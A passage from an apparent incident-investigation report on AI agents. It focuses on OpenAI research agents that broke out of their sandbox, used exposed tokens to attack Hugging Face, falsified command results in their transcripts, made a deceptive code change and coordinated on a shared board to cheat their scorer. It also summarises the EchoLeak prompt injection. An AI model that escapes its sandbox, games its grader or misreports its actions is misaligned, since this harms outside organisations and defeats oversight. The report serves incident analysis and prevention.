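Evidence on anchoring is mixed. At the same company, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes and took about 20% longer to get through review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. Reviewers are therefore giving agents' work some scrutiny. But *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) finds that accepted changes from OpenAI's Codex agent closed in a median of 18 minutes, compared with 3.9 hours for people's changes. Codex may get easier tasks, as *How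 Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests.

None of these figures measures whether reviewers checked the code independently. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that agents' descriptions of their changes are associated with whether projects accept those changes, but that earlier studies offer little evidence on how individual reviewers judge the code. A direct test would compare how many faults reviewers find in the same changes with and without the agent's explanation.

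### Management of change

In 1974, staff at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, removed a damaged reactor from a row of six and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. Nobody with suitable training checked the design. According to the official inquiry, the pipe failed two months later and caused an explosion that killed 28 people.

Chemical companies now use a procedure called management of change to catch such decisions, and US rules on process safety have required it since 1992. Before changing a process, a company must record the technical reason, the effect on safety, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who has to authorise it. It must also train the affected staff before restarting. The rules exempt a "replacement in kind", a part that meets the same specification as the old one.

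An upgrade to a new AI model should always trigger a review. Even if the new model fits the same harness and takes the same instructions, it is not a replacement in kind, because no specification covers everything a model might do. Upgrades during development also need review, because the risks of internal testing grow with a model's abilities, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges. The table suggests how an AI company could handle this and other changes.

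| Change | What to re-test | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| New model or new stage of training | Every safeguard that depends on the old model's behaviour | Head of the team that wants it and an independent safety officer |
| New tool, credential or shared service | What the agent can reach, directly and through the service | Owner of the affected system |
| Temporary removal of a classifier or monitor | Whether the remaining safeguards are sufficient | Safety officer, with an end date |
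| Looser rules for review or approval | Whether reviewers still catch planted faults | Head of engineering and safety officer |
| Restart after an incident, such as OpenAI's on 7 July | Whether the agent can still do the same thing by another route | Head of the incident response and safety officer |

Giving an existing agent a new job should count as well. The hazards that Carlucci and colleagues list include a task beyond what the company has validated. Hochstein expects some companies to let agents respond to operational alerts before people do, which would require giving those agents permission to change live systems on their own. Hochstein worries that in a complex emergency the agents would make matters worse before anyone called a person.

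The safety officer's independence is important. After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but safety staff at the agency's centres still depended on the activities they oversaw for funding. Other improvements disappeared over time, partly because of decisions by the White House and Congress.

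### A procedure for a model upgrade

The following illustrative procedure builds on two of Carlucci and colleagues' safety constraints, which require a company to keep its safeguards matched to the model's actual abilities and to remain able to return to an earlier state.

1. The team that wants the new model records how it differs from the old one in training, tools, instructions and permissions, and which tasks it will do.
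2. The safety team lists every safeguard that someone tuned or tested with the old model, and sets the result that each must now achieve.
3. Testers run the new model in isolation on long tasks, some of them impossible, and record how fast it works and what it does when something blocks it.
4. They test the monitor on the new model's records, add dangerous actions that it should detect, and measure how long staff take to stop the agent.
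5. If a safeguard misses its target, the company improves it or limits the model to work that the existing safeguards can cover.
6. Engineers practise stopping the new model and restoring the old one.
7. The head of the team and the safety officer sign, and either can refuse.
8. A small group uses the model for two weeks. The signatories then examine alerts, near misses and new exceptions before they extend access.

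For OpenAI's research model, the first step would have recorded that its training encouraged persistence and collaboration between agents. That record should have prompted someone to test the separation between runs, though the connection is easier to see in hindsight.

A review like this can become a formality, as NASA's did, if the people who sign off see only the project team's own results. The safety team therefore needs enough staff and computing time to run its own tests. Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions also helps. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents but only 3% of its requests for permission. Many of the rejected plans were probably unhelpful rather than dangerous, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a plan than to one more command in a long series.

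### Indicators of drift

Growth in the number of changes has no clear start date, so it may never trigger a review. Companies can detect it with leading indicators, which are measurements that tend to worsen before an accident. The first three indicators in the table are similar to measures that Carlucci and colleagues recommend.

| Indicator | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
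| Age of exceptions | Days since someone first granted each extra permission | A renewal makes an old exception look new if the company counts from the latest approval |
| Alert-to-action time | Minutes from an alert until the last affected agent stops | An average can hide a few very slow responses |
| Changes per reviewer | Changes per week divided by the number of active reviewers | Large and small changes count equally |
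| Detection of planted faults | Share of deliberately faulty changes that reviewers reject | Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted ones |

The third measure, the number of changes per reviewer, understated how much more reviewers had to read, because AI-written changes at He and colleagues' company were about 56% larger than comparable ones.

A company should decide beforehand what value of each indicator will trigger the same kind of review as a new model does. For example, it could stop expanding an agent's use if changes per reviewer rise by half, and resume only after a test with planted faults. Managers should not reward staff for good indicator values, though. He et al. warn that a count stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and reviewers can easily improve their speed by approving everything.

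Outsiders also need some of these figures, because they cannot tell from a published safety framework whether its safeguards still work. Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies publish aggregated values and give the full data confidentially to a designated auditor, because a detailed list of open exceptions would also help an intruder.

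## Collecting evidence and re-running the agent

After an incident, investigators have to establish what an agent did, what information it was working from and what it could access. Most of the evidence is digital, so it is easy to copy or lose. Investigators can also run the agent again with one condition changed, whereas they could not repeat an explosion at a plant.

### What an investigator needs

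Ezell and colleagues divide the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Each helps test a different explanation of the incident, whether the cause lies in how developers built the agent, its circumstances, or how it handled the task.

Their example is EchoLeak, a weakness researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data. Public notices described what could happen but not why the assistant complied. The model may have mistaken the instructions for a request from its user, or recognised that they came from someone else and followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email as the model received it, the prompts passed between the assistant's components, and the model's reasoning.

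The table is based on Ezell and colleagues' list. They advise storing complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation begins. The retention periods are suggestions that extend this advice.

| Evidence | Causal question | Who usually holds it | How long to keep it | Privacy or secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request and outside text the agent read | Did something in the input set off the action? | Developer or the company using the agent | Initial period, longer for high-risk uses | Personal data, confidential documents |
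| System prompt and harness logs | Did the instructions or surrounding software mislead the model? | Developer or the company using the agent | Same as the request | Trade secrets |
| Chain of thought | What did the agent take its task and limits to be? | Developer | Same as the request | Trade secrets, user data repeated in the reasoning |
| Actions, results and times | What happened, and in what order? | Developer and owners of the systems reached | Longer than the text, if storage is limited | Passwords, other people's data |
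| Model version, settings and change log | Did an update introduce the behaviour? | Developer | While the version is in use and for some years after | Trade secrets |
| Access to the model | Does the behaviour recur, and when? | Developer | Until the investigation closes, even if the model is withdrawn | Model weights, dangerous abilities |
| Tool versions, permissions and credentials | What could the agent do, and who had allowed it? | Tool provider, user or the company using the agent | Same as the actions | Account details |
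| State of each tool before and after | What did the agent change? | Tool provider or system owner | Copy at once, keep until the investigation closes | Customer data |

Investigators need a record of each change to a model to test whether a combination of changes caused an incident. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model began to flatter users. OpenAI suspected that several training changes, which had each looked beneficial, had together caused the problem.

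The most useful detail about a tool is often how the agent got access to it. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record whether a credential came from the user or the developer, or whether the agent created its own account. In July 2026, agents used tokens that strangers had left exposed on the internet. A request with such a token looks to the receiving system like a request from the token's owner.

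The time of each action also matters, but the transcripts that OpenAI gave the outside investigators didn't include it. Wijk and colleagues estimated the times from clock readings that happened to appear in the agents' transcripts. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds. But the known times were mostly close together, and the worst error was about nine hours. In an incident where defenders had less than half an hour between two important steps, an error of that size could make an effect appear to come before its cause.

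### Retention and the flight recorder

Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Such limits protect users' privacy, but 30 days may be too short for an investigation. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, 91 days after the first file from an agent appeared on the package server. Anthropic discovered in late July that its models had entered real companies' systems as early as April. Both cases involved the companies' own tests, where customer privacy gave little reason to delete records, but a customer's agent could also go wrong unnoticed for that long.

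Some customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest strict conditions for such agreements. They also recommend longer retention for agents that handle money or sensitive accounts, even if nobody has reported a problem. A developer could reduce the loss of privacy by deleting the text of conversations early and keeping the list of commands, destinations and times for a year.

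Aviation has a similar problem with short recordings. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The aircraft landed safely, but its cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and recorded over the accident before anyone secured the device.

A flight recorder is better protected than most agent logs. Its case is built to survive a crash, it stores a standard set of measurements, and the crew cannot rewrite them. An agent's log can contain far more, including every document the agent read and its written reasoning. But the developer under investigation usually holds the only complete copy, and the agent may have access to part of the system that produces the log.

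### Containment and preservation

Responders to an incident need to stop the agent, revoke its credentials and rebuild the machines it reached. Each of these steps can destroy evidence.

On 5 July OpenAI preserved the storage of its compromised package server before it rebuilt the server. According to Wijk and colleagues, however, OpenAI said that switching to a new server erased all the messages on the first message board. The preserved copy may still contain them. The outside team saw only one transcript from before the switch and no messages from the ten days before it, so it had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing.

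Later in July, OpenAI removed the files from the account at Organization 1 from public view but kept them, which allowed it to find the Hugging Face credentials that linked the two investigations. If responders had deleted everything, they might have stopped the agents without learning whom else they had harmed.

A company can reduce the conflict by deciding on an order beforehand, for example:

1. Cut the agent's network access and suspend its processes without ending them.
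2. Revoke its credentials, and record what each one opened and when the agent last used it.
3. Copy the memory, disks and logs to storage that the agent cannot reach.
4. Copy any shared service that it could write to, and ask other affected organisations to keep their logs.
5. Delete what the agent left behind and rebuild the machines.

If the agent is breaking into another organisation's systems and suspending it would take too long, responders should end its processes, even though this loses whatever was in memory. They should rarely need to do this, because the first three steps can take seconds if engineers have automated them.

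Some evidence disappears without anyone deleting it on purpose. In July, the agents' containers sometimes reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state and removed its recent activity from the transcript. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets removed 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the message board. One agent later found messages it had written but had no record of sending.

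### What the chain of thought can establish

An agent's commands show that it entered a system, but rarely whether it knew it lacked permission. Its chain of thought sometimes shows this, and few human intruders leave such clear evidence of what they knew. In July, one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

An agent's beliefs may also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers. They kept looking for ways to cheat because they thought an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by the wrong route. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not set up that check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting what they already had. An investigator can learn from the chain of thought why the agents continued,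 but needs the system documentation to discover that they were mistaken.

Motives are harder to establish. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the hour when the most new agents joined. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions to their tasks or records of other agents' attempts. The model judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30, but the team did not check the classifications closely. Most agents apparently wanted both, so Hugging Face's belief that the intruder wanted solutions conflicts less with the outside team's conclusion than it first seems.

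A chain of thought can also be unfaithful, meaning the written reasoning does not match the process that produced the action. Ezell and colleagues note that this limits its use as evidence. Investigators should therefore compare the chain of thought with the agent's behaviour, especially when they draw a conclusion from something the agent left out of it.

For example, a scan of the agents' reasoning alone could easily underestimate deception in July. Wijk and colleagues' scans found only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding detection by people. Yet one agent described a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository as temporary network diagnostics, which looks like an attempt to mislead whoever read it. The agents do not seem to have disguised their reasoning on purpose, though. Wijk and colleagues searched for plans to do so and found none, possibly because OpenAI tries not to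 train its models on their chains of thought.

### Altered transcripts

The agents tried much harder to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified commands or results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%), although OpenAI said that no attempt it saw affected its graders' and monitors' logs. In one case, an agent appeared to run a command that should have returned "REAL", but the transcript contains "SPOOFTEST" because a different command had run.

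The two statements may refer to different kinds of tampering. In the first kind, agents had gained control of the software that ran their commands, so the transcript accurately recorded a false result. The second kind is changing a stored transcript afterwards, and the outside team found no agent that had succeeded in doing this by 13 July. OpenAI may have meant only the second kind. But Wijk and colleagues think a model scoring the runs would probably have read transcripts like the ones they received. If so, OpenAI's statement is too broad.

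All the falsified results they found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations were visible in the transcripts. They found no sign that anyone had used the method to hide part of the intrusion. The figure of 96 is probably too low, though, because the AI model that searched for such cases missed some, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. Any falsified results that did successfully hide something would also be the hardest to find.

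An investigator can guard against this by comparing two records when the agent could not have altered both. If the transcript shows a harmless command but the network log shows a connection to another company at the same moment, one of them is incomplete or false. Hugging Face's logs were valuable because the agents' control over OpenAI's machines did not give them control over records held elsewhere. Developers can create a similar check by sending each command to a separate log before it runs and recording on the host machine what actually ran.

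### Sampling the transcripts

The outside team's first results came from a badly incomplete set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for known signs of the intrusion. To test its coverage, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the main board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those to a transcript it had. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

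A search for known signs will tend to find agents that behaved as investigators already expected. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set, using a simpler rule that included any run by the two models that mentioned the main board's location during the week in question. Of another 100 random messages, the team traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six to a likely author or script, leaving one unexplained.

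Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their final set produced well over 95% of the relevant messages on the board. With one miss in 100, the usual statistical calculation supports a figure of at least about 95%, so "well over" slightly overstates the result. They put the share of activity recorded lower, at just over 90%, because many transcripts had gaps or ended early.

The method is still good, and other investigators could copy it with little effort. They need two separately collected sets of records, here the messages and the transcripts, and can then measure how much of one appears in the other. The method cannot detect agents that communicated only elsewhere. It also cannot show whether anyone had deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after other agents had regained administrator rights on the server. Wijk and colleagues consider deletion unlikely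 but could not rule it out.

### An OpenAI model as the analyst

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model processes), so nobody could read them all. Wijk and colleagues used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a person, and wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators then checked selected passages by hand.

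GPT-5.6 Sol was a questionable choice of analyst because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out that it lied or gave a misleading account. They noticed no lies but were not confident they would have detected one.

They did notice a bias in the analysis agents. One described the malicious change to Hugging Face's repository without making clear that the change was deceptive. A second suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. This is poor judgement whether or not either analysis agent meant to mislead, since the agents on the message board had no authority over Hugging Face's code.

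Analysis agents also made ordinary errors. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified commands, which the team found only in its third period at OpenAI. Findings that rest on a quoted message or a traced action are therefore more reliable than claims that a behaviour was rare. For instance, the team reports that three to six agents considered alerting a person and that none did, but the number that considered it could be higher.

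A model from another developer would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, though the models could still make some of the same errors. Investigators can also hide known examples among the transcripts and count how many the analyst finds. If it finds 18 of 20, they have some basis for estimating how many real cases it missed.

### Automated failure attribution

Researchers call the task of finding the agent and step responsible for a failure automated failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for it in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They collected records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent AI systems. For each failure, people marked the agent responsible and its decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed.

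The researchers tried three ways of using a language model as the investigator: reading the whole record at once, going through it step by step, and repeatedly deciding which half contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent but only 14.2% for naming the exact step. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may do much better. The gap still matters because an engineer who knows only which agent failed may not know what to repair.

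The benchmark also assumes a single decisive error. That suits a team of agents that gets a calculation wrong, but it suits July's events less well. Hundreds of agents pursued several routes at once, so if one agent's step had been corrected, another agent might still have made the discovery. Whether an error was decisive depends on what would have happened without it. People who label a record have to imagine the answer, but an investigator with the right access can test it.

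### Changing one condition

To re-run an agent, investigators restore the same model version, harness, instructions, tools and settings. They first repeat the run under the original conditions to see how often the behaviour recurs, then change one condition and compare the rates. They can also load a transcript up to a chosen step and continue from there, which saves time if the decision they are investigating came after two days of work.

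Investigators can re-run an agent hundreds of times, which they can't do with a burst vessel at a plant. After the bookseller's agent sent a deletion to the live database, for example, an engineer could copy both databases into a sandbox and run the agent 300 times with their original, nearly identical names, then 300 times with clearly different ones. If wrong deletions fall from 15 to 3, the names probably contributed. The engineer could then restore the original names and test a more precise request.

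The number of runs matters because a model's output varies even when its input does not. If an agent misbehaves in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance of seeing nothing in 20 attempts:

(1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If an agent misbehaves in 5% of runs, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 1% takes about 280 runs under each condition, by the usual statistical standards. A company that re-runs its agent ten times and reports that the problem has gone may have missed it by chance.

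A large evaluation already contains something like re-runs, because many near-identical agents work on similar tasks. In July, the agent that started the main message board did not know that others had set up a board about five hours earlier. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes. This repetition suggests that stopping one inventive agent would not have prevented the behaviour for long.

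### OpenAI's preliminary results

OpenAI has published three results about what made the agents misbehave. No one outside the company has reproduced them, and OpenAI describes the work on the harness as preliminary.

The first is that the 198 unsolved tasks, out of 898, made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

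(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

This correlation is very strong, but OpenAI did not test for causation by changing the tasks. Agents with unsolvable tasks may also have worked for longer and so had more time to find the board. Unsolved tasks are also an imperfect measure of impossible ones. Wijk and colleagues cite ExploitGym's estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. That is more than the 22% of tasks that no model had solved, so models may have exploited some of those programs by an unintended route.

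The second result, that participation rose with reasoning effort, is closer to an experiment because OpenAI set the amounts of reasoning. But OpenAI does not say whether it assigned them at random, and agents that share a board influence each other. The result also does not show whether more reasoning made an agent more willing to break rules or only gave it more opportunities.

The third result was a hundredfold drop in infrastructure compromises with a product's harness and system prompt. Here OpenAI did change the conditions, and this is the best evidence of the three that a practical measure would help. However, OpenAI's report names the product as ChatGPT in one place and as Codex, its coding agent, in another, and it gives neither the original rate nor the number of runs. If the original rate was 10%, showing a hundredfold fall with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 runs without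 a compromise.

| Result | Type of evidence | Main doubt | Re-run that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved tasks dominate the board | Correlation | Agents with these tasks may have had more time to find it | Repair half of the tasks, chosen at random |
| Participation rises with reasoning effort | Comparison of levels set by OpenAI | Agents influenced each other | Assign effort at random and give each group its own board |
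| Compromises fall over 100 times with a product's harness and system prompt | Intervention | Two things changed together | Change the harness and the prompt separately |

The last re-run would need few resources and would show whether the prompt or the harness produces more of the effect. If it is the prompt, developers can add it to research runs immediately, but they will be relying on the model to follow instructions. If it is the harness, they should find out which of its controls are responsible.

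### Where re-runs fall short

Some of the conditions present in July no longer exist. OpenAI has removed the package server from its research environment, and Hugging Face has closed the routes the agents used. Investigators would have to recreate both, since they cannot repeat the intrusion against a real company. They would also need to run many agents at once, because much of what happened depended on messages between them. A re-run with a single agent might show why an agent looked for a way out of its sandbox, but not why hundreds of agents abandoned other projects on 11 July.

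A model that recognises a copied environment as a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, or worse if it assumes that nothing real is at stake. Anthropic's models attacked real systems partly because they took them for part of an exercise, so a harmless result in an artificial environment is only weak evidence about the real one. Investigators can look for signs of recognition in the chain of thought and vary how realistic the copy is. If the rate of misconduct changes with the realism, they should not rely on the rate from either version. Newer models may also have been trained on public accounts of the incident and know what the investigators are looking for.

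The most serious obstacle in this case is that the main model is unavailable. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The outside team therefore could not re-run any decision by the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. Tests on GPT-5.6 Sol are a poor substitute, because OpenAI had trained the research model differently and it behaved differently in July. Withdrawing the model was sensible while OpenAI's systems were insecure. The company says it moved the model's files to restricted storage, so unless it deletes them, it could still allow a few controlled runs on machines with no outside connection.

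## Working from the timeline to the causes

A reliable timeline shows investigators the order of events, but not which ones caused the incident. To call an event a cause, they need a reason to think that things would have gone differently without it. On 9 July 2026, for example, two agents gained control of the machine that hosted their containers, and two days later agents were inside Hugging Face. But agents had already reached the internet through the package server on 8 July, so the intrusion might well have happened without the takeover on 9 July.

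A cause can also be missing from the timeline. OpenAI's table of key events has entries for 26 and 29 June but none for 27 June, when on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The report mentions this only in its narrative. Causal analysis methods help investigators notice such gaps, though some extend the search much further than others.

### From a single chain to a whole organisation

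Five Whys, a method from Toyota's factories, has the narrowest scope. Its only input is a description of the problem. A team asks why the problem happened, then asks why about each answer until it reaches a cause it can correct. Taiichi Ohno, the engineer behind Toyota's production system, gave the example of a machine that stopped. An overload had blown the fuse because a bearing lacked oil. The oil pump was drawing too little because its shaft was worn, and the shaft was worn because metal scraps had got into the pump, which had no strainer. A new fuse would soon have blown too, so the remedy was to fit a strainer.

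The output is one chain of causes and usually one remedy. A team can produce it in an hour without special training, but most "why" questions have several true answers, and the team follows only one.

Investigators can use a fault tree to keep track of several possible causes. They put the incident at the top and join the conditions beneath it with AND if all were necessary, or with OR if any one was enough. They then use logs and other evidence to cross out the branches that played no part.

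For the July intrusion, the top event could be "an agent runs a command on a Hugging Face worker". Three conditions sit under it, joined by AND: the agent could reach Hugging Face, it had an account that could upload a dataset, and the worker processed the dataset unsafely. The package server and the web cache sit under the first condition, joined by OR. Investigators can cross out the web cache if July's records show no sign of its use. The finished tree shows which combinations of conditions were sufficient for the accident. Removing any one of the three conditions would have blocked this route.

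Mylius, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, used language models to infer candidate causes for fault trees from incident reports. This can save time early in an investigation, but published reports rarely contain the logs investigators need to rule out wrong causes.

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) takes in supervisors and managers as well. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for aviation, using Reason's distinction between active failures and latent conditions. Analysts start with an account of an accident and assign each human contribution to a category on one of four levels:

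- **Unsafe acts:** errors of skill, judgement or perception, and violations of rules.
- **Preconditions for unsafe acts:** for example fatigue, poor communication in the crew or bad weather.
- **Unsafe supervision:** for example inadequate oversight, a badly planned operation or failure to correct a known problem.
- **Organisational influences:** for example staffing, budgets, procedures and the company's attitude to safety.

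HFACS produces a profile of the accident that analysts can compare with hundreds of others. The decision at OpenAI to let the run continue could count as a failure to correct a known problem. The lower levels of HFACS fit an AI agent less well, because they have a category for pilot fatigue but none for habits that training has rewarded.

AcciMap, which Rasmussen introduced, includes causes outside the organisation. Analysts draw horizontal levels, with government at the top, then regulators, company management, technical management, the people doing the work, and the equipment. They place each decision or event on its level and draw arrows to whatever it influenced. A map of the July intrusion would include ExploitGym's developers, who had unintentionally published impossible tasks, and the strangers who had left login tokens exposed. AcciMap has no fixed list of categories, so analysts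 can include anything relevant, but different teams' maps may be hard to compare.

The most demanding of the five methods is CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), the investigative counterpart of STPA. Leveson, who developed it from her accident model STAMP, divides it into five parts:

1. Investigators define the losses and hazards, and list the events without assigning blame.
2. They draw the control structure as it was at the time.
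3. For each controller, they establish its responsibilities, what it did or failed to do, what it believed, and why its decision seemed reasonable.
4. They look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication, unclear responsibilities or gradual change.
5. They recommend improvements and assign someone to check whether these work.

In the third part, investigators need interviews as well as logs to explain why the controls did not prevent the loss. The explanation will often involve people who never touched the system that failed.

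### Categories made for AI agents

Ezell and colleagues adapted this kind of human-factors analysis to AI agents. They kept the chain of causes but replaced the categories with system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same between uses, such as its training, system prompt and harness. In May 2025, for instance, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, without any prompting from users.

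Contextual factors are specific to a particular use of the agent and concern the task, the tools or the information available. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that bases its advice on a customer's past orders. When a limit on requests blocks access to those orders, the agent gives generic advice instead. The same model would give better advice with a working tool.

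Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. For example, a coding agent that is adding card payments to a website might overlook existing code and write a duplicate (observation), or fail to realise that subscriptions need repeated billing (understanding). It might build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one is available (decision-making), or leave out the code that handles failed payments (action).

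These categories are meant to suggest hypotheses and remedies, and several can apply at once. If hidden text on a web page leads an agent to reveal private data, the agent's developer can improve input filtering, and the company using the agent can block the page. Ezell and colleagues accept that the boundaries are blurred. For example, a badly designed reward is part of the system but also defines a task.

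A more serious limitation is that the three new categories leave out the two upper levels of HFACS, which cover supervisors and managers. The new categories have no obvious place for an employee who sees a warning and lets the agent continue.

### Three analyses of the July intrusion

Suppose a security engineer applies Five Whys to the intrusion. The agents got into Hugging Face because they had reached the internet. They had reached the internet because the package server passed on their requests, and it did so because they had exploited a flaw in its software. The flaw had not been fixed because nobody knew about it. The engineer can now report the flaw to the supplier and install the fix, and so stops asking why.

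A researcher who trains models may instead answer the first question by saying that the agents attacked Hugging Face because they were looking for a way to pass their tests. They had not passed in the intended way because many of their tasks were impossible. They did not give up because OpenAI had trained the main model to persist, and similar workarounds had earned rewards. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original and copied it exactly, and the reward it received reinforced the behaviour. This chain of causes ends at a habit that training rewarded, so the remedy is to change the training.

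Both chains fit the evidence, and OpenAI has acted on both. The risk is greater in a company where only one of these specialists attends the meeting.

Ezell and colleagues put training, task and reasoning in separate categories. The rewards are a system factor, and so is a change that OpenAI found in one of the training runs behind the main model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, increased sharply.

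The contextual factors include the impossible tasks, the shared server, the exposed tokens and the large computing allowances. Vague instructions were probably not a factor. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that an agent had to use one specified weakness and would fail if it used another route.

The most important cognitive error was the agents' belief that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. Another was one leading coordinator's hope that Hugging Face's systems might supply the programs under test. The coordinator apparently lost interest in the attack when other agents found no evidence of this.

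The belief about the scorer may well have been a cause of the intrusion. If the agents had known there was no such check, they could have submitted the answers they already had and stopped. Hugging Face might then have been spared, but the agents would still have had the habit of cheating, and OpenAI would have received many false passes and overestimated its models.

An investigator using CAST would add the decision of 27 June and ask who took part in it. Alignment researchers may have been better placed than security staff to judge whether unplanned cooperation between agents was dangerous, but OpenAI does not report that the responders consulted any. OpenAI says such behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incidents.

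OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must take part in a response. It will also clarify who may isolate systems, have affected organisations notified, and approve a restart. These plans suggest responsibilities were unclear in June, although OpenAI has not said so directly.

The investigator would also question OpenAI's summary of the causes as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The summary lists impossible tasks, the models' persistence and messages between agents, but no decision by staff. Not all three were unexpected, since OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model to persist and staff had already noticed the messages twice.

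| Analysis | Main causes | Where it stops | Likely remedy | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Whys, led by a security engineer | Unknown flaw in the package server | At a flaw the supplier can repair | Repair and isolate the server | Why agents attacked the server |
| Five Whys, led by a training researcher | Impossible tasks and rewards for workarounds | At a rewarded habit | Change the training | Why the alert did not stop the run |
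| Ezell and colleagues' categories | Rewards (system); impossible tasks and shared server (context); false belief about the scorer (cognitive error) | At the agent and its surroundings | Change the training, repair the tasks, separate the runs | Decisions by staff |
| CAST | All of these, plus the decision of 27 June and unclear ownership | At the organisation's control structure | Name who must respond and who may stop a run | Reasons that only interviews could reveal |

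### Solutions or the scorer

OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and attacked Hugging Face to find or steal them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer so that they could deceive it.

The outside team's case rests on more than its rough classification of 100 agents' motives. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so there would have been no solution to steal. They also had the expected answers, but lacked a way to make them look honestly earned. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most activity on the main message board served three projects with this aim. Agents tried to replace the programs under test with easier versions, alter their own transcripts and interfere with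 the scoring. Some left programs that would report on the scorer after their own runs had ended.

Some evidence also supports OpenAI's account. On 8 July agents asked on the board for public material about the tests, and the next morning the board's founder identified a restricted Hugging Face dataset containing another model's attempts at similar tasks. These records could have served either purpose, since they might contain a solution or show how the scorer had judged one.

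The classification also covers only agents that joined during a single hour. Agents that began looking for credentials two days earlier may have had different reasons. Some agents had no definite plan. The AI model classified 44 of the 100 agents as exploring opportunistically and 25 as acting on an assignment from another agent. Each agent could have several reasons.

The remedy depends partly on the motive. If the agents wanted solutions, OpenAI should keep solutions and past attempts off the public internet, or write new tasks for each evaluation. Neither measure would do much to stop an agent that believes its task is impossible and is trying to deceive the scorer. For that case, OpenAI should run the scoring where agents cannot reach it and keep a separate record of their actions. It could also tell agents how the scoring works, but only if the scorer checks their methods, because otherwise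 an honest description would make cheating easier.

Repairing or removing the impossible tasks would help in either case, so OpenAI can begin there without settling the dispute.

Neither account fully explains why some agents risked failing their own tasks to help others. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that recruited others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' runs. The recruits had little computing allowance left. One hesitated and asked for a two-hour delay. Another agent told it that its own score was already lost and that the result would "save hundreds", and the hesitant agent apparently agreed.

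Many volunteers thought that seeing the expected answer had spoiled their chances, so they believed they were giving up little. Even so, a more secure scorer would not stop an agent from obeying agents it knows nothing about. OpenAI plans to train agents to be more resistant to messages from unverified channels.

### What the agents knew

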